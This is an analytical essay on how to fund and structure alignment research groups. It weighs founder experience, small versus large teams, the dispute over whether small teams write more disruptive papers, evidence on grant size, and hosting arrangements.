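Selection could also worsen the results of some junior founders. People whom no organisation will hire give up little by starting their own, so some may go ahead with a weak idea. Their results could be poor even if their youth does no harm.

The best way to avoid this problem is to compare the same person at different ages, as Sinatra and colleagues did for scientists. Azoulay and colleagues tried something similar with the share prices of Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google. Growth over the following five years peaked when Bill Gates was 39, Steve Jobs 48, Jeff Bezos 45 and Google's founders 36. Because these founders had all succeeded young, the researchers argued that talented people can do well early and still improve. But four of the most successful companies in history are a poor test of this, and a company may grow faster later for reasons unrelated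 to its founder's age.

### How much carries over to alignment

The result most likely to apply to alignment is that founders do better with experience in their own industry, though that experience probably doesn't have to be in alignment itself. The researchers divided the American economy into 1,065 narrow industries, but alignment would still share one with a great deal of other research. A founder who had spent three years on ordinary machine learning research might well count as an insider. This helps a field in which few people have worked for ten years, because it can draw on experienced people from elsewhere, as Apollo did with its chief operating officer and Timaeus with its research director.

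However, alignment founders have no market to correct them, so they may depend more on their own understanding of the risks from AI, as Habryka argued. Long experience in a neighbouring field may not provide that understanding. We cannot learn from the data on start-ups how much this matters.

These studies' measures of success are also poorly suited to alignment research. Azoulay and colleagues counted employees. Redwood would have looked excellent by that measure a year after its founding, shortly before its leaders lost faith in both its research programmes. Gompers and colleagues counted companies that went public. Going public depends partly on investors' confidence, much as an alignment group's growth depends on what a few funders believe. Citations are closer to the purpose of research, but a paper can be widely cited without making AI systems safer.

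Newcomers might still have an advantage in alignment, as they did in the early years of quantum mechanics, because alignment's basic ideas are unsettled and a young theorist has less to unlearn. This seems much less true of experimental work. Redwood's early staff, for example, lost time because they didn't know the machine learning literature well enough.

A founding team can also combine people with different amounts of experience. Across the partnerships and corporations with known owners, the average age was 42.7 for a firm's youngest founder and 44.6 for its oldest. In the fastest-growing 0.1%, the youngest founder was about the same age, averaging 42.3, but the oldest was older than in other firms. This fits Kidd's suggestion of pairing people with complementary strengths, and gives funders a reason to ask about the whole team's past work, not just the chief executive's. It gives less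 support to a team of 25-year-olds with one older adviser, because even the youngest founders of these firms were usually middle-aged.

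## Many small groups or a few larger teams

A funder who knew which founders to back would still have to decide how many groups to divide people among. Suppose thirty people want to do alignment research and three of them have led research. They could form ten groups of three, most without an experienced lead, or three groups of ten, each with one experienced lead.

We don't know how thinly the field now spreads its people, because nobody seems to have published a 2025 or 2026 count of alignment organisations with their sizes. Kidd's figure of about 150 covers every kind of organisation that promotes AI safety, and Hobbhahn's estimate of full-time staff dates from 2023, so we can't combine them to get an average size.

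### Reasons to spread out and reasons to combine

Nobody knows which alignment agenda will work, or who will turn out to be good at the research. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn argued for betting on more people because exceptional researchers are hard to identify in advance. He was answering the objection that a few exceptional people will do most of the valuable research and that they already get jobs. Once their research shows who they are, they can still choose to work together, roughly as Timaeus did when it merged into Resolution.

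Spreading people out also limits the damage from one bad judgement. When Redwood's leaders overestimated interpretability, they put dozens of junior people to work on it at once. Larger organisations also tend to change direction slowly. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post said that teams within an organisation share a reputation, so one team's failure can hurt the others.

Larger teams, however, make better use of mentors' time. If three experienced leads divide their time evenly among ten groups, each group gets about a day and a half of a lead's week. Larger teams also lose fewer people to administration. If running an organisation takes one person's full time, ten groups of three have 20 people left for research, and three groups of ten have 27. The real gap is probably smaller, because a group of ten needs more management than a group of three.

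Colleagues in a larger team can also catch each other's errors. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* presents the case for big centres in science generally, which is that they let researchers share expensive facilities and build on one another's results, while small groups often have too few people for this. In alignment, the closest equivalent to an expensive shared facility is computing power. Another commenter on Hobbhahn's post worried that more independent organisations would also mean more conflicts between them and more people whose mental health deteriorates unnoticed.

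### How far a small group's chances can fall

If n groups succeed or fail independently, and each has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to the thirty people, with made-up chances.

| Arrangement | Each group's chance | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups of ten | 30% | 66% | 0.9 |
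| Ten groups of three | 15% | 80% | 1.5 |
| Ten groups of three | 10% | 65% | 1.0 |
| Ten groups of three | 7% | 52% | 0.7 |
| Ten groups of three | 5% | 40% | 0.5 |

The two arrangements break even when each small group has just over a 10% chance of success. A small group has about a third of a large group's people, so it needs about a third of the large group's chance of success. Splitting up is a mistake only if the chance of success falls faster than the headcount. This could easily happen if splitting leaves most of the small groups without an experienced person, but it is much less likely if several people in each large team could lead a group.

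The formula also assumes that groups fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose all ten small groups work on the same agenda, and there is a 50% chance that a basic assumption behind it is false, in which case they all fail. For each group to keep an overall chance of 10%, its chance must be 20% if the assumption is true. The chance of at least one success is then

0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 45%

Three larger teams with unrelated agendas would still have a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. Ten groups sharing one idea are therefore less diversified than three with different ideas.

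However, shared risks don't change the average number of successes, which is still one for the ten small groups. That average is a better guide if progress comes from adding up many partial results, but if alignment needs a single breakthrough, the chance of at least one success matters most, and so does variety.

### Whether new groups bring new ideas

A critic of one planned AI safety incubator doubted that making it easier to start organisations would produce much variety. People tend to start organisations in areas that already have jobs, recognised skills and willing funders, because starting there is easiest. If an incubator made every kind of organisation easier to start, founders would still have the same reason to choose the easy kinds. The critic wanted incubators to focus on people whose ideas are hard to explain to funders.

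The same critic objected to Hobbhahn's suggestion that new groups could replicate other people's work or extend existing agendas for a year, because it left out the option of using that time to understand the problem better and look for a new approach. Founders could change direction later, but the critic thought this was uncommon unless they had planned to from the start. Expecting founders to have a concrete plan within a few months would also select against neglected ideas. A group with six months of funding may not survive beyond that if it tries something risky, so the critic thought two years of guaranteed funding was a more realistic minimum for exploration.

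Catalyze's first cohort gives some support to this criticism. Two of its technical proposals aimed to automate alignment research, and Luthien built on Redwood's work. But Aintelope and Live Theory had more unusual ideas, so the programme did not simply copy larger organisations.

Refine set out to produce new research agendas, but its organiser considered none of them radically different. Timaeus did introduce a new agenda, largely because a mathematician from outside the field was willing to work on it. These few cases suggest that the number of organisations is a poor measure of diversity, and that recruiting people from other disciplines may increase diversity more than adding organisations would.

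### Replication, duplication and isolation

More than one group can usefully work on the same question. Laurito and colleagues, for example, did useful replication work when they tried and failed to reproduce an experiment by Farquhar's group. A second group can also be worthwhile when it tries a different method on an important problem. If two groups each have an independent 30% chance of solving it, the second raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 30% to 51%. The second group adds almost nothing if both use the same method and would fail for the same reason.

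Duplication is wasteful when neither group knows about the other, or when a group carries on after somebody else has done the job better. Other people's work overtook one of Timaeus's projects and several of Mehta's tools.

Groups can also be too isolated to build on each other's work, even when their subjects don't overlap. Apollo's early secrecy about interpretability made this more likely. So did Cadenza's separate copy of EleutherAI's software library, because improvements to one version would not automatically reach users of the other. This waste is harder to notice than duplication because it doesn't leave two groups with the same result. Funders could reduce it with little effort by asking applicants what others have already tried and expecting them to publish failures.

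### Small teams and disruptive papers

The best-known evidence that small teams do more original work comes from a study of papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. The 2017 version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans), covers more than 50 million of them, and the version *Nature* published in 2019, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, covers more than 65 million.

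They called a paper disruptive if later papers cite it but ignore the work it built on, and developmental if later papers tend to cite both. The index is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only its references. D runs from −1 (entirely developmental) to 1 (entirely disruptive).

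In the 2017 version, disruption fell by 70% for papers as teams grew from one member to fifty. A solo author was as likely as a team of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes and controlled for topic. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans advised funders to behave like venture capitalists and back many smaller, largely disconnected efforts.

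But the index is sensitive to how many references a paper has. Suppose 30 later papers cite a paper but none of its references (F), 10 cite both (B) and 60 cite only its references (R), so D is 0.2. If the paper had cited more of the earlier literature, ten of the 30 might also cite one of the added references, which would make F and B both 20, and R might rise to 160. D would then be zero, though the paper would be just as original. Larger teams usually cite more references, so they could score lower for this reason alone.

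Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, tried to remove this bias from data on 7.8 million articles. They found that larger teams had only a very small disadvantage, and that the relationship between team size and disruption turned positive at eight or more authors. They also objected that Wu and colleagues had mostly reported percentiles. Most papers score close to zero, so a tiny difference in D can change a paper's percentile a lot.

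Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*. They reproduced the positive effect but attributed it to counting only five years of citations. When they counted ten years or more, larger teams again looked less disruptive. They argued that work by small teams takes longer to attract attention. If so, a funder could easily give up on a small group too early.

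Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, analysed 47 million papers. When they randomly deleted references until teams of every size had reference lists of similar length, large teams went from scoring as less disruptive than small ones to scoring as more disruptive. They then designed a new index that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. The average score on this index rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index is also much better than the original at distinguishing prize-winning and other celebrated papers from ordinary ones.

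Lin, Yang and Wu replied within the same month, in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), that the new index makes almost any important paper look disruptive. Few later papers cite a paper's more obscure references, so a much-cited paper nearly always comes out ahead of them, and these easy comparisons dominate the average. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 had negative scores on the original index, and 106 of those had positive scores on the new one. Lin, Yang and Wu also compared papers with equal numbers of references and found that larger teams were still more likely to produce strongly developmental work.

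Both of the latest papers are preprints, and the dispute is still open. The criticism of the new index seems strong, because a measure that classifies nearly every great paper as disruptive can't distinguish the two kinds of contribution. But the original finding is still sensitive to how researchers count citations and references, so it isn't a good enough reason for a funder to choose small groups.

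Even a settled answer would be hard to apply to alignment. All of these studies measure team size by counting a paper's authors, but an organisation of forty people can publish papers with three authors. Wu and colleagues also found consistent exceptions in engineering and computing. Researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences, but the study's database covered only journals. Much alignment research appears at conferences or online.

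The 2017 version also reports that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government agencies. This result is more troubling for anyone who wants to fund small groups for their originality. Wu and colleagues suggested that reviewers may be conservative, that applicants may write proposals to suit them, or that a funded plan may restrict a small team. The critic of the incubator similarly worried about asking new groups for a detailed agenda too soon.

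### Many small grants or a few large ones

Research on grant size is less contested. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution. They compared each researcher's grants over four years with four measures of output: papers, citations, citations to the best paper, and the number of highly cited papers. They described the relationship as

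I = aFᵇ

where I is impact, F here is funding, and a and b are constants. If b is below 1, doubling a grant less than doubles the output, so the same money achieves more when divided. If b is above 1, larger grants are better value.

Their main analysis estimated b for each measure in each discipline. The twelve estimates ranged from 0.22 to 1.14. Seven were clearly below 1, and the other five were not clearly different from 1. Funding explained only 3% to 28% of the differences between researchers.

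Fortin and Currie also compared one researcher on a double grant with two on ordinary grants. The better-funded researcher's best paper would be expected to get 58% more citations than the best paper of one ordinary researcher, but 14% fewer than the best paper from the pair, because researchers vary so much that adding a second one helps more than doubling the first one's grant. This is the same reasoning as in the diversification table, but supported by real data.

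However, the Canadian researchers all had university posts, and their grants paid for expenses such as supplies, fieldwork and students. Every recipient was already qualified to run their own research, so splitting the money did not leave anyone without an experienced lead. The study is good evidence for dividing money among able researchers, but it did not test what happens when a funder divides a few mentors among many juniors.

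A wider review by Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reached a similar conclusion about money. In 17 of the 19 studies it covered on grant size and research performance, larger grants brought no benefit, worse results, or diminishing gains above some threshold. The threshold varied widely, even between American health institutes. At one, gains became modest above roughly $250,000 to $300,000, while at another, returns began to diminish only above about $4.5 million. More than half of the literature concerned the United States and Canada, and nearly half covered medicine, so these findings don't establish the right grant size for an alignment group.

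Grants can also be too small. Aagaard and colleagues cite many studies that favour teams averaging about five to eight people. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reports a minimum useful size of around five to eight and no conclusive evidence that larger groups are more efficient. The two reviews probably draw on some of the same studies. If the range applies to alignment, a researcher working alone is far below it, Hobbhahn's groups of up to five are at its lower edge, and Apollo's first team of eight was at the top.

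This would suggest splitting the thirty people into about five groups of six. If each group had a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 67%, about the same as in either of the original arrangements. The five groups would do better only if six is a more productive size than three or ten, and two of them would still need to find an experienced lead.

### Groups inside a host organisation

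A new group could instead work inside an established organisation that supplies what a small group lacks. These arrangements differ mainly in who controls the research.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the questions | What the host provides |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal sponsorship | The group | Legal status, payroll and control of the money |
| Semi-independent group | The group, within agreed limits | The same, plus office space and experienced researchers who read its work |
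| Subordinate team | The host | Everything, including day-to-day management |

University laboratories are semi-independent, since a professor chooses the questions but the university employs the staff. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post pointed to alignment groups at MIT, Berkeley, New York University and Cambridge, but acknowledged that perhaps only professors could start more.

Another commenter proposed fully subordinating the teams to their hosts. That would help with supervision and secrecy but lose most of the benefit of diversification. If three hosts choose the questions for ten teams, the field may be relying on only three judgments about what to study.

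Semi-independence keeps more variety, but it still exposes every group to the host's mistakes. Suppose a host's help raises each of ten groups' chance of success from 10% to 15%, but there is a 20% chance that the host collapses or loses its funding, causing all ten to fail. The chance of at least one success is then 64%, about the same as if the groups had worked alone. If the help raises each group's chance only to 12%, the chance of at least one success falls to 58%, which is worse than working alone. If the groups are instead split evenly between two unrelated hosts that each raise their chances to 15%, it is 69%. These figures are invented, but the example suggests that a host has to improve its groups' research substantially to make up for the shared risk, and that relying on one dominant host would be unwise.

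Willing hosts may be hard to find. In 2023 another commenter was surprised that so few organisations hired people with new or unusual agendas, and could name only FAR, which seemed small. Hosts also have a reason to prefer groups whose work helps their own.

Hosting offers a way around the problem of short grants. The critic of the incubator suggested giving an experimental organisation short-term funding while supporting its people for longer. A host could do this by employing researchers for two years and reviewing their project after six months. If the project looked hopeless, the researchers could start another without losing their income, and their leader would find it easier to admit that the first had failed.
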